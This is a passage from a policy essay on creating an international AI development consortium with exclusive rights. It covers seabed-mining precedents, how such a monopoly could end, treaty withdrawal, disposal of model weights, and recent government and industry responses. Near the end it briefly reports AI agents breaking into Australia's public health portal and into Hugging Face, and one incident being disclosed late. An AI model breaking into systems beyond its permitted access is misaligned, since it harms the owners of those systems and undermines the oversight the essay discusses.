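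Applications made outside the Convention also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise. The International Seabed Authority warns that this could undermine the Enterprise's ability to take part in mining at all. The threat is serious because the reserved sites are almost the only thing the Enterprise can offer a partner.

The United States argues that the Convention's mining rules are a contract among its members, and that other countries keep their older freedom to use the high seas. France and many other members reply that any mining outside the Authority breaks international law. In July the Authority's members discussed asking an international tribunal for an advisory opinion, but could not agree on whether to ask or what the questions should be. They will return to the subject in 2027.

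The Authority has also struggled to discipline companies that deal with both sides. In January 2026 it asked 21 contractors about possible breaches of their obligations. Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining challenged the inquiry before the same tribunal, which in July ordered the Authority to follow due process and give them the information they needed to answer. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Council extended Nauru Ocean Resources' exploration contract that month, even though The Metals Company was seeking American permits for the same areas. Several governments said the extension did not prejudge the inquiry.

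NOAA has since certified an exploration application from The Metals Company's American subsidiary, the first it has certified in Trump's current term. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that conservation groups sued on 30 September, alleging that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to see. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects NOAA to decide on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December. If NOAA grants the permit, the subsidiary may begin commercial mining before the Enterprise forms its first joint venture.

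### What carries over to AI

The Enterprise lost its exclusive rights during the negotiations, then lost the money and technology it had been promised before it could use them. Both times, the countries with the mining technology could go ahead without the Enterprise. The United States would have at least as strong a position in talks about MAGIC, because the leading American companies already have the chips, staff and models. China would have the same advantage to a lesser degree.

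A parallel system, in which companies could mine alongside the Enterprise, saved the seabed talks, but it would not do the same for an AI consortium. Letting companies build frontier AI alongside MAGIC would bring back the race that MAGIC is meant to end, whereas a second mining company does not make the Enterprise's mine more dangerous. Forethought's proposal leaves more room for compromise, because its treaty already lets the project approve outside training runs.

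The method for dividing sites might still be useful for sharing computing power. A company that wanted permission for a large cluster could build two of equal value and let an international laboratory choose one. But the nodules that the Authority reserved decades ago are still on the seabed, while AI chips become uncompetitive within a few years. If the laboratory were as slow to start as the Enterprise, its cluster would be nearly worthless by the time it was ready to use it.

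The clearest difference is that there was no commercial seabed mining industry in 1982, and there is none now. The Convention asked companies to share a business that they hoped to start, and delay cost them little, especially after metal prices fell in the 1980s. Even so, negotiators had to make allowances for early investors. Under the 1994 Agreement, a company that had spent at least $30 million on research and exploration before the Convention took effect could count as financially and technically qualified if its government vouched for the spending. Anthropic alone has committed about 30,000 times that amount to future computing. An AI consortium would have to displace an established industry, so it would probably meet much stronger resistance than the Enterprise did.

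The Authority could also spend decades on its mining rules because nobody was mining the seabed at a commercial scale. AI companies are already developing frontier models, so governments negotiating over AI would have to decide what those companies could do in the meantime. Otherwise, the companies would have a reason to build as much as possible before the talks ended.

Seabed mining is a poor guide to how frightened governments would act, because the Enterprise was meant to share wealth, and a country that refused to join did not endanger its own people. If American leaders believed that uncontrolled AI could kill their citizens, they would have a reason Reagan lacked to accept an international operator. But the same fear could make them less willing to share control with other countries, and governments would still have to agree on who paid and who owned the technology.

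The consortium would also have a weaker legal claim to exclusive rights than the Authority has. No country owns the deep seabed, so the Authority's members can at least argue that nobody may mine it without their consent. Data centres stand on national territory, so a country outside an AI treaty could reasonably claim the right to decide what happens in them. In countries that do join, however, this makes enforcement easier, because police and inspectors can enter a data centre much more easily than they can stop a mining ship in the mid-Pacific.

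The Metals Company's position shows a risk for Forethought's project, which would also rely on private contractors. Greenpeace told the Council that the company had drawn on data collected under an Authority contract for its American application. An AI contractor could likewise learn from the project's research, then continue on its own if the American government withdrew from the project and gave the contractor a licence. The project could require contractors and their parent companies to give up all project data and model weights if they sought such a licence, but an American court might not enforce this against its own government's wishes. Keeping part of the weights and half the chips in other countries, as MacAskill suggests, would protect the project more reliably.

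The founders of a consortium should also be wary of promises to pay later. The Enterprise's loans were due only after the Convention took effect, and by then the members had cancelled them. MAGIC would be safer if countries had to deliver their money, chips and first staff before the treaty came into force, because they would then risk losing a working laboratory if they tried to renegotiate.

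## When and how would the monopoly end?

If governments granted a consortium exclusive rights, they would have to decide how long those rights should last. The monopoly would depend on a ban on other developers and an exemption for the consortium, and these two rules could end at different times. The main plans do not provide for this, and only Forethought's sets a deadline for replacing its terms.

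### How long each plan would last

Forethought's draft treaty is temporary. Members would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years after the project builds AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The draft does not specify what the new terms should achieve or what happens if members miss the deadline.

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's proposal, also began with interim terms. Its members meant to replace them by 1970 but took until 1973, and the old terms stayed in force in the meantime. The permanent terms reduced American power by capping each member's share of the votes on the new governing board at 40%. For the AGI project, what happens if members miss the deadline for replacing the interim terms would probably matter more than the deadline itself. If the interim terms stayed in force, the United States could keep its 52% by rejecting every replacement, assuming that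 new terms needed the same two-thirds vote as an amendment. If they lapsed, a large enough group of other shareholders could threaten to let the project collapse.

The first laws proposed in *A Narrow Path* should hold off superintelligence for 20 years, but this period is not an expiry date for the monopoly. Once the international institutions were in place, countries would develop a science of measuring intelligence and ways to make powerful AI safe by design.

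Hausenloy and colleagues give MAGIC no end date and no procedure for giving up its monopoly. Proof of safety would determine what MAGIC could build next, but not when anyone else could. Under the proposal, if MAGIC succeeded completely, member states would deploy its systems and share the profits, but companies would still be unable to compete.

MIRI's agreement would have unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. Besides the conditions on alignment and misuse, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that leaders might want to solve unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability before lifting the restrictions. A longer list of conditions would make reopening safer, but it would also make it easier for a government opposed to reopening to find an unmet condition.

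### How each kind of ending can fail

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke examines how arms-control and environmental treaties end. None lists conditions that would end the whole treaty once countries met them. An AI treaty that ended once there was evidence of safety would therefore be unusual.

A fixed date is easier to verify and has many precedents, but companies can prepare for it. Suppose the limit on training runs is 10²⁴ FLOP, and the chips a company buys for permitted work are enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. When the ban expires, the company could immediately start a run a thousand times larger than the old limit, and nobody would have studied the models in between. Raising the limit tenfold each year would spread the same increase over three years. A fixed date can also arrive before negotiators are ready. New START, the last treaty limiting American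 and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor in place.

Safety evidence is closer to what governments care about, but much harder to judge. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge was opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have relied on a safeguard that the public could break.

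The consortium would have most of the evidence on whether everyone could develop frontier AI safely, but it would lose its monopoly if it reported that they could. Companies waiting to resume development would have an incentive to say that it was safe. An independent body would therefore need to choose the tests and run them on the consortium's models.

Governments could instead end the ban after a period without serious AI accidents. Such a period would be weak evidence that more powerful systems are safe, and someone who wanted the ban to continue could deliberately cause an accident. The treaty would also have to define how much harm makes an accident serious. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a treaty that required zero incidents might never end.

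An ending based on capability could come too late. Forethought's five-year period starts only at AGI, which by its definition must be cheaper than human workers. A system might automate AI research while still costing more than humans in other jobs, such as plumbing. The period could then start after the intelligence explosion that the project is meant to manage. The draft does not specify who would appoint the expert committee that decides when the project has reached AGI. If appointing the committee counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could choose the members alone. Each year that the committee delayed its finding would extend the interim terms by a year, though never beyond 2045.

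The outcome of a vote to end the monopoly would depend on who can vote. The If Anyone Builds It treaty draft lets any country block a change to the main text, which could keep the ban in place after nearly everyone wanted to end it. MIRI's later agreement lets its executive council, initially only the United States and China, make amendments by consensus, while other members can only recommend them. Those two governments could therefore end the ban for the whole world. In a consortium, the voters would also be owners who profit from the monopoly, so countries that enforce the ban without owning much of the project should have a separate vote on renewal.

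Finke recommends combining an expiry date with safety conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This would give experts time to work out the conditions, but a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that only some members might need to approve, which would help if the government likely to refuse were not one of them.

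### Two treaties that reached their deadlines

The European Coal and Steel Community ended on schedule when its 50-year treaty expired on 23 July 2002. In 1952, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had put coal and steel, two industries essential to war, under a common authority, though companies continued to run the mines and steelworks.

Before the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) Treaty expired, the ECSC's members had arranged to move its work gradually into the European Community, according to CVCE, a research centre on European integration. When the treaty expired, ownership of the ECSC's funds reverted to the member states, according to their 2002 decision in the *Official Journal of the European Communities*. CORDIS's *Commission to control coal and steel research* put the assets at about €1.6 billion, which the ECSC had raised through levies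 on coal and steel. Under the *Protocol on the financial consequences of the expiry of the ECSC Treaty* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2001), the European Community took over everything the day after the treaty expired and reserved the income for coal and steel research.

After the European Coal and Steel Community ended, the European Commission still had to manage its old loans for years. The European Court of Auditors' *Winding-up of the European Coal and Steel Community nearly completed as planned* reports that low interest rates eventually left too little income to sustain the research programme. But transferring the Community's work was easy because the same governments had already built a successor. The founders of an AI consortium could similarly name a successor in the treaty and start transferring work several years before the deadline.

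The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a deadline, but its members used the occasion to make the treaty permanent. Article X called for a conference after 25 years to extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to let it end. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) reports that many countries without nuclear weapons feared an indefinite extension would let the five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs forever without being held accountable.

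Indonesia and South Africa therefore tied the extension to stronger reviews and disarmament goals, including a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and talks on a fissile material treaty. The conference also endorsed a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Arab states describe this endorsement as their reason for accepting the extension, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The conference adopted the final text without a vote, making the treaty permanent "as a majority exists" in favour (United Nations, 1995).

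Countries finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. There is still no treaty on fissile material and no zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. The countries without nuclear weapons had traded their one chance to withhold an extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for promises they could not enforce. Making the treaty permanent did have an advantage, because the prospect that it might soon expire could have encouraged some of them to start weapons programmes as insurance.

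Most members of an AI consortium would be in a similar position to those countries, since they would enforce a ban that exempted a laboratory they did not control. Fixed terms would let them renegotiate at each renewal, but each term would have to be long enough that members did not spend it preparing to leave.

### What a country could take if it left

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a country leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the other members. If a treaty has no exit clause, a member may leave without that consent only if the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. Neither the MAGIC proposal nor Forethought's draft includes an exit clause, so a country that wanted to leave could have a weak legal case.

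A member that wanted to leave could argue that circumstances had changed fundamentally. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, this argument works only if the change was unforeseen, removed an essential basis of the agreement, and radically transformed the remaining obligations. Finke thinks one likely case is a non-member getting a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the members have. But MAGIC's supporters have discussed this danger since 2023, so a court might well decide that the members had foreseen it.

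Arms-control treaties usually let a country leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before it took effect, and withdrew again in 2003. Many governments do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

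Finke would require four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. This would give members time to respond before an outsider that had just acquired the necessary chips could catch up. MIRI would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other members could still attack its AI facilities later if it tried to build superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents orderly withdrawal as one of several ways to avoid military conflict, but a country leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to spend its last year disabling its own chips.

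MIRI mentions stronger barriers to withdrawal that members could add. The United States and China could install off switches in each other's clusters, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Countries could also put important data centres in a third country, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

The location of the consortium's assets would largely determine what a departing country could take. If the United States left Forethought's project, it would have half the project's computing power on its territory, probably the contractor's staff, and any decrypted models running there. The draft makes the project the owner of its models, but ownership would offer little protection against a government that already had a copy. The Netherlands would leave with less computing power, but it could restrict exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. Most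 of MAGIC's members could take only their returning scientists, though a home government might refuse to enforce the scientists' secrecy and non-compete agreements.

When Britain left Euratom, the two sides likewise agreed that Euratom would stop owning the special fissile materials in Britain at the end of 2020. A consortium could accept a similar rule for buildings and ordinary chips, but it should require a departing country to return or delete model weights. It could also repay the country's investment in instalments and stop paying if the country broke the ban.

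### What would happen to the models, chips and staff

The plans say little about how to dispose of a consortium's assets. The table sets out what four possible endings would probably require.

| End state | Model weights | Patents and secret methods | Data centres | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed competition | Several approved companies get copies | Any qualified company can use them for a set fee | Companies buy or lease them, with a cap on each company's share | Free to join competitors after a short wait |
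| Permanent public utility | The consortium keeps them and sells access | It publishes safety methods and keeps the rest | The consortium keeps them | Permanent employees under outside supervision |
| Transfer to members | Each member gets a copy | Every member can use them | Host countries take them and compensate the others | Return to national laboratories |
| Closure | The consortium deletes them or seals them under several countries' keys | It publishes safety results and seals dangerous methods | Owners convert them to permitted work or dismantle them | Governments fund other jobs, and secrecy duties continue |

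Licensed competition would require more than lifting the ban, because new companies could still be years behind unless the treaty made the consortium share its trade secrets. Legal protection for those secrets would have no fixed expiry date. A patent normally gives an inventor exclusive rights for about 20 years in return for publishing the invention, so a secretive laboratory would probably apply for few patents. Some of its applications might never become public, because American agencies can order inventors to keep them secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951.

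Intelsat's members turned it into a private company in 2001 and became its shareholders. A small intergovernmental organisation remained to oversee its public-service duties. By then Intelsat had many commercial rivals, but an AI consortium would have no lawful rivals in its member countries. Forethought's treaty would let members vote, by a two-thirds majority, to transfer intellectual property to one or more private companies. Transferring it to only one company would replace the public monopoly with a private one.

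Making the consortium a permanent utility would make sense if the most advanced AI remained too dangerous to have several owners. The utility would need an outside regulator to set prices and stop it from cutting off customers for political reasons. The ban on competitors would continue indefinitely, so governments should have to choose this outcome openly instead of reaching it by missing a deadline.

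Giving each member a copy of the model's weights would be less fair than it looks. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but running many instances of the model takes chips, so the United States could do far more with its copy than New Zealand could. The transfer might also create several military rivals with equally capable models, and each copy would be another target for thieves.

Governments might close the consortium's laboratory if the consortium concluded that it could not make stronger systems safe. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and inspectors later compared its production records with the uranium it still had. Inspectors could not verify the deletion of model weights this way, because copying a file leaves the original intact. Members would therefore have to keep monitoring large chip clusters for years after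 the laboratory closed.

### Ending too early or too late

MIRI thinks a five-year pause might greatly reduce the danger but might also be too short. It prefers an agreement that can last for decades, since leaders could still end it sooner. This is a good argument for a halt that binds everyone, where the main downside of waiting is the loss of AI's benefits. The argument is weaker for a monopoly, because the consortium could use the extra years to increase its power and might eventually be able to refuse to give it up.

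Limits on the consortium's power would make a longer monopoly safer by lowering the chance that it becomes permanent. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that opening development to everyone today would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that each year of safety research reduces this chance by a fifth. Suppose also that the monopoly has a 1% chance each year of becoming impossible to end, and that this would be equally bad. The combined risk is lowest, at about 7.9%, if governments wait four years before opening development. If they wait ten years, it is 10.5%, which is higher than the risk of opening development immediately. If the annual chance of a permanent monopoly is only 0.2%, the best wait is about 11 years, and the combined risk falls to 3%.

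Governments could reduce both dangers by letting the consortium's exemption expire before the ban on everyone else. For example, the exemption might last five years and the ban seven. If members failed to agree on a renewal, the consortium would have to stop training models above the threshold, but companies would still be banned from training them for two more years. Blocking a settlement would therefore not prolong the advantage of the consortium's owners or bring immediate open competition. The stop would be easier to enforce if the chips needed regular approval from several members to keep running.

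The two-year gap would work less well if an important country stayed outside the treaty. That country could continue developing frontier AI while the consortium paused, and members would soon face pressure to renew the exemption on whatever terms the consortium's largest owner demanded.

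## How governments, companies, experts and the public have responded

The question of how to end a consortium's monopoly arises only if governments are willing to create one. Many political and company leaders now want limits on frontier AI, but this is weak evidence that they would support a consortium. A person can support outside testing, a slower pace or even a ban on superintelligence without wanting to exempt one laboratory.

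### What governments have signed

Governments made four notable agreements on AI in the second half of 2026. In July, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In September, Finland and Norway led a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), and the White House agreed to a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with six companies. The Paris Call followed in November.

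| Agreement | Signers | Main content | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 29 countries, including China and Russia | Cooperation to make AI beneficial, safe and fair | A cooperation organisation in Shanghai |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Mandatory testing before release, common standards, incident reports | A possible institution for standards and verification |
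| Joint Commitment | The White House and six companies | Internal controls, outside auditors, board reviews | None |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies by 10 November | Shared methods of evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, early warnings | A possible mechanism for sharing incident reports |

None of these agreements, as published or as the press describes them, proposes an exclusive developer. The Call for Control comes closest. Its signers ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring countries together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. A consortium would need to do much of the same work. But under the Call, passing a threshold would only lead to a meeting, whereas MAGIC would require everyone outside the consortium to stop before passing one.

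The signers of the Call for Control and the Paris Call include many of the governments that a consortium would have to recruit. MacAskill wants eight American allies as founders, and at least six of them (Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) have signed one or both. Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest as the host for MAGIC, signed the Call for Control. So far these governments have asked for something closer to a body that inspects AI development than a laboratory that carries it out.

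In the Paris Call, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers agree that no single state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". MAGIC's supporters could accept this, even though it reads like a rejection of any monopoly, because national regulators would still have to enforce the ban. Other parts of the text are harder to reconcile with a monopoly. The signers want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development, and developers promise to design their models so that they can be shut down, including during training. Both commitments imply that companies will keep building models.

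The text and the list of signers were still changing when leaders announced the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version, published a day later, includes verification as well. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signers but drops the Japanese company Sakana AI. Verification would be useful to any treaty, but the signers do not specify who would verify what. Neither version lists the United States, China, Google or Meta.

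Some governments support joint AI facilities, but without exclusive rights. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, compared a plan for large shared computing centres to a CERN for AI. The centres were meant to let more companies and scientists train very large models, whereas an exclusive consortium would be the only body allowed to develop frontier AI.

### The American refusal

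The United States has rejected much milder plans than MAGIC. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said that the country totally rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*; Axios, 2025). Other Council members disagreed about whether governance should be centralised or left to each country, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

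Kratsios repeated the position at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. Trump took the same position at the UN that September, adding that the United States was well ahead of China and would remain so. A government that refuses international rules for its AI companies is very unlikely to let an international body take over their main business.

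Kratsios also disputes the reasons for a consortium. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, published by the American think tank CSIS, quotes him describing existential risk as an "ideological fixation". CSIS also notes that the administration wants other countries to adopt American AI.

Forethought's project is easier to reconcile with the American position than MAGIC because the United States would largely control it. But the administration is already offering its allies American technology without giving them shares or votes. It would need a reason to offer more, such as believing that an intelligence explosion was near or that the United States could not build AGI without its allies' chipmaking equipment.

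The Joint Commitment of 29 September relies on companies to supervise themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, keep them from hacking other systems, and hire outside auditors. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

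The companies have since agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, considers the commitment a largely positive step towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. James Görgen, a critic of the companies, objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that the auditors' reports would go to a committee of each company's own board rather than to a public authority. This is a serious weakness in a safety agreement, but correcting it would require only a regulator and not a monopoly.

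### National control as a competitor

If the US government decided that frontier AI was too dangerous to leave to private companies, it might take control itself instead of creating an international project. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to be the first to build AGI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a more gradual process it calls soft nationalisation. Companies would stay private, but officials would get early access to models, then a say over their release, and eventually priority in using them.

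The US government has already begun to exert more control over AI companies. Early in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Companies now voluntarily give officials early access, and the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Trump has also shown interest in public stakes in the leading companies. According to the *Review*, full nationalisation remains an option for a crisis, because taking over companies would raise difficult questions about compensation and constitutional law.

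China has less need to seize its AI companies because it can already direct them through procurement, registration rules and the allocation of computing power. A takeover might also drive away the researchers it depends on.

National control of AI developers could make a consortium easier to create, because a government could offer its developers to an international authority, as the United States offered its bomb plants in 1946. But the government would also have more to lose, since its armed forces and intelligence agencies would by then rely on the models. I expect the second effect to be larger, at least while each government thinks it can win the race.

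### China's organisation and the UN's appeals

WAICO began as a Chinese proposal and now has 29 founding members, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan also signed the Call for Control, so countries can belong to both groups. In *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, President Xi Jinping presents WAICO as a response to developing countries that want a part in AI development and governance. The article describes an organisation for cooperation and governance and does not mention a joint laboratory or a ban on other developers.

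China would have trouble accepting the inspections that a monopoly on frontier AI requires. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that China cannot let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training processes, while the United States has no incentive to restrict its own industry by treaty. It concludes that neither country could currently accept an enforceable agreement. Chatham House was assessing AI agreements in general, but its argument applies more strongly to a consortium, which would require China to close its frontier projects as well as open its data centres to inspectors.

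António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for limits several times but has not called for a single developer. At WAICO's launch, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". That objection applies to Forethought's nine founders as much as to the present industry. In September, he called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to world leaders, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

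On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight would suit a system of several regulated developers, but a consortium would need it too. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to do most of the work.

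### What the companies support

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He asked for common standards for testing models, assessing risks and keeping people in control, and for fast reporting of incidents. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted the standards to support both open and closed developers and not to protect established companies from new ones. He was therefore asking for rules that many developers could meet rather than for a monopoly.

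Altman also warned that no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else". Opponents of a consortium could cite this warning against giving one body so much power. Supporters could reply that a laboratory answerable to many governments would be less dangerous than a company answerable to its shareholders, a comparison Altman did not address.

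His standard for risk would be as hard for a consortium to meet as for a company. He told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether estimated at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. If nobody can make that case, an international laboratory should not train the model either, which is MIRI's position.

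Dario Amodei told the same meeting that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company". Both men promised to slow down if necessary, but ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. Their other option was an agreed limit on the yearly growth of AI capability. Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 2026 resembles the second option and would keep the companies separate.

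OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A new consortium could not rely on this promise, because the consortium would start behind the companies and OpenAI would decide whether the conditions applied.

Employees of AI companies have asked for more government involvement than their employers usually do. Constantin reports that 1,134 people at several AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools could help regulators slow several companies at once, or help a consortium's members enforce a ban. The request leaves open who should build frontier AI, so it is not an endorsement of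 a monopoly.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are preparing a different institution from the proposed consortium. Görgen reports that they have been meeting since July to create a self-regulatory body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. He doubts that the companies should write the rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it sent a message to a public mailbox.

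Even some of the industry's fiercest critics want regulation rather than a single developer. After the Security Council meeting, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called for licences before development and before release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to AI that improves itself. Under his plan, companies could still build any AI they could show to be controllable.

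### What experts have assessed

Specialists who have written about a single project disagree about its safety, power and feasibility, and even MacAskill supports his own version only tentatively. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio took a position between monopoly and open competition, arguing for a network of publicly funded laboratories in several democracies. With only one laboratory, a single accident or seizure of power could defeat the whole project. A network would reduce that danger, but it would give thieves more targets, and the laboratories might start to compete.

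*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) examines how such a laboratory might work if countries became willing to cooperate much more closely than they do now. It compares the laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project" and draws lessons from Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses. Biosafety Level 4 laboratories are a useful model for containment, because they have long experience with it, but a less useful one for exclusivity, because many countries have them.

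Figures from Chatham House show how far public institutions are from being able to run a frontier developer. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. At that rate, the companies would spend the institute's two-year budget in a little over two hours, and the $15 billion that the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative seeks for its laboratory in about ten days.

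Surveys of experts have mostly been more useful for measuring concern than for choosing an institution. In late 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Researchers with that concern might favor a consortium, a ban that applies to everyone, or much stricter licensing.

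For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues asked experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 people replied. Nearly all agreed that the companies should assess risks before deployment and accept outside audits. The survey was premised on there being several developers, so its results don't show whether these experts would prefer a single developer.

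### What polls have asked the public

Polls in Britain and the United States have found large majorities for restricting advanced AI. YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October that year. Both sponsors campaign for restrictions, so the wording deserves scrutiny.

| Poll | What respondents supported | Share | Policy it concerns |
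|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI | A law requiring developers to prove that systems are safe before release | 87% | Licensing |
| YouGov for ControlAI | Outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% | Ban |
| Future of Life Institute | Not developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% | Moratorium or permanent ban |
| Future of Life Institute | Robust regulation of AI | 73% | Common rules |

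None of these four results is about a treaty or a single developer. The British result on smarter-than-human AI suggests support for a ban, but respondents could want the ban to cover an international laboratory too. The American figure of 64% combines people who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe with people who would never allow it. Only the first group could support a consortium to build superhuman AI without contradicting their answer.

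Polls about restricting AI companies could mislead people about support for a consortium. Suppose 35% of people want nobody to build superintelligence, 30% want an international consortium to build it, and 35% want several regulated companies to do so. A poll that asked whether governments should stop companies from building superintelligence would find 65% in favour. A campaigner for a consortium could cite that majority, even though 70% of people would prefer something else.

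A better poll would ask people to choose among these options and explain that the consortium would be exempt from a ban that applied to everyone else. It should also vary who leads the laboratory and where it is, because an American might accept one led by the United States but reject one in Singapore. To measure the response to exclusivity, pollsters could describe the same laboratory with exclusive rights to half the sample and without them to the other half, then compare the answers.

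### What would count as a change in political support

More signatures on the Paris Call, new members for WAICO, or another poll in favour of banning superintelligence would not be evidence of growing support for a monopoly. A proposal that mentioned a "CERN for AI" would count as support only if it also barred everyone else from the work reserved for the consortium.

An endorsement of an exclusive developer means more from a government that would have to give something up. Finland or Kenya could support one while giving up little, since neither has a leading AI company to close. It would be a major political change if the United States or China publicly offered to end its companies' frontier training once the other did the same, and to leave that work to a joint laboratory. China would also have to accept inspectors in its largest data centres, and the United States would have to withdraw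 its objection to centralised control.

Smaller steps could come first. The countries that signed the Call for Control could consider a joint laboratory with exclusive rights when they explore a new institution. Members of Congress could try to turn a bill like Sanders's into a law creating the monopoly. A leading company could agree in writing to give up its own frontier projects and work for the consortium, on terms its shareholders had approved. Allied governments could commit money and chips in advance.

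A serious accident might speed up the creation of a consortium. Chatham House expects that lasting AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, and Hogarth made a similar prediction in 2023. But a crisis may not lead to a consortium. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, governments and companies called for standards, voluntary audits and incident reports. A worse accident would probably bring stronger measures, but governments would be able to impose national control more quickly than they could agree on a treaty. Supporters of a consortium would need a draft treaty, a site and several committed governments ready beforehand.
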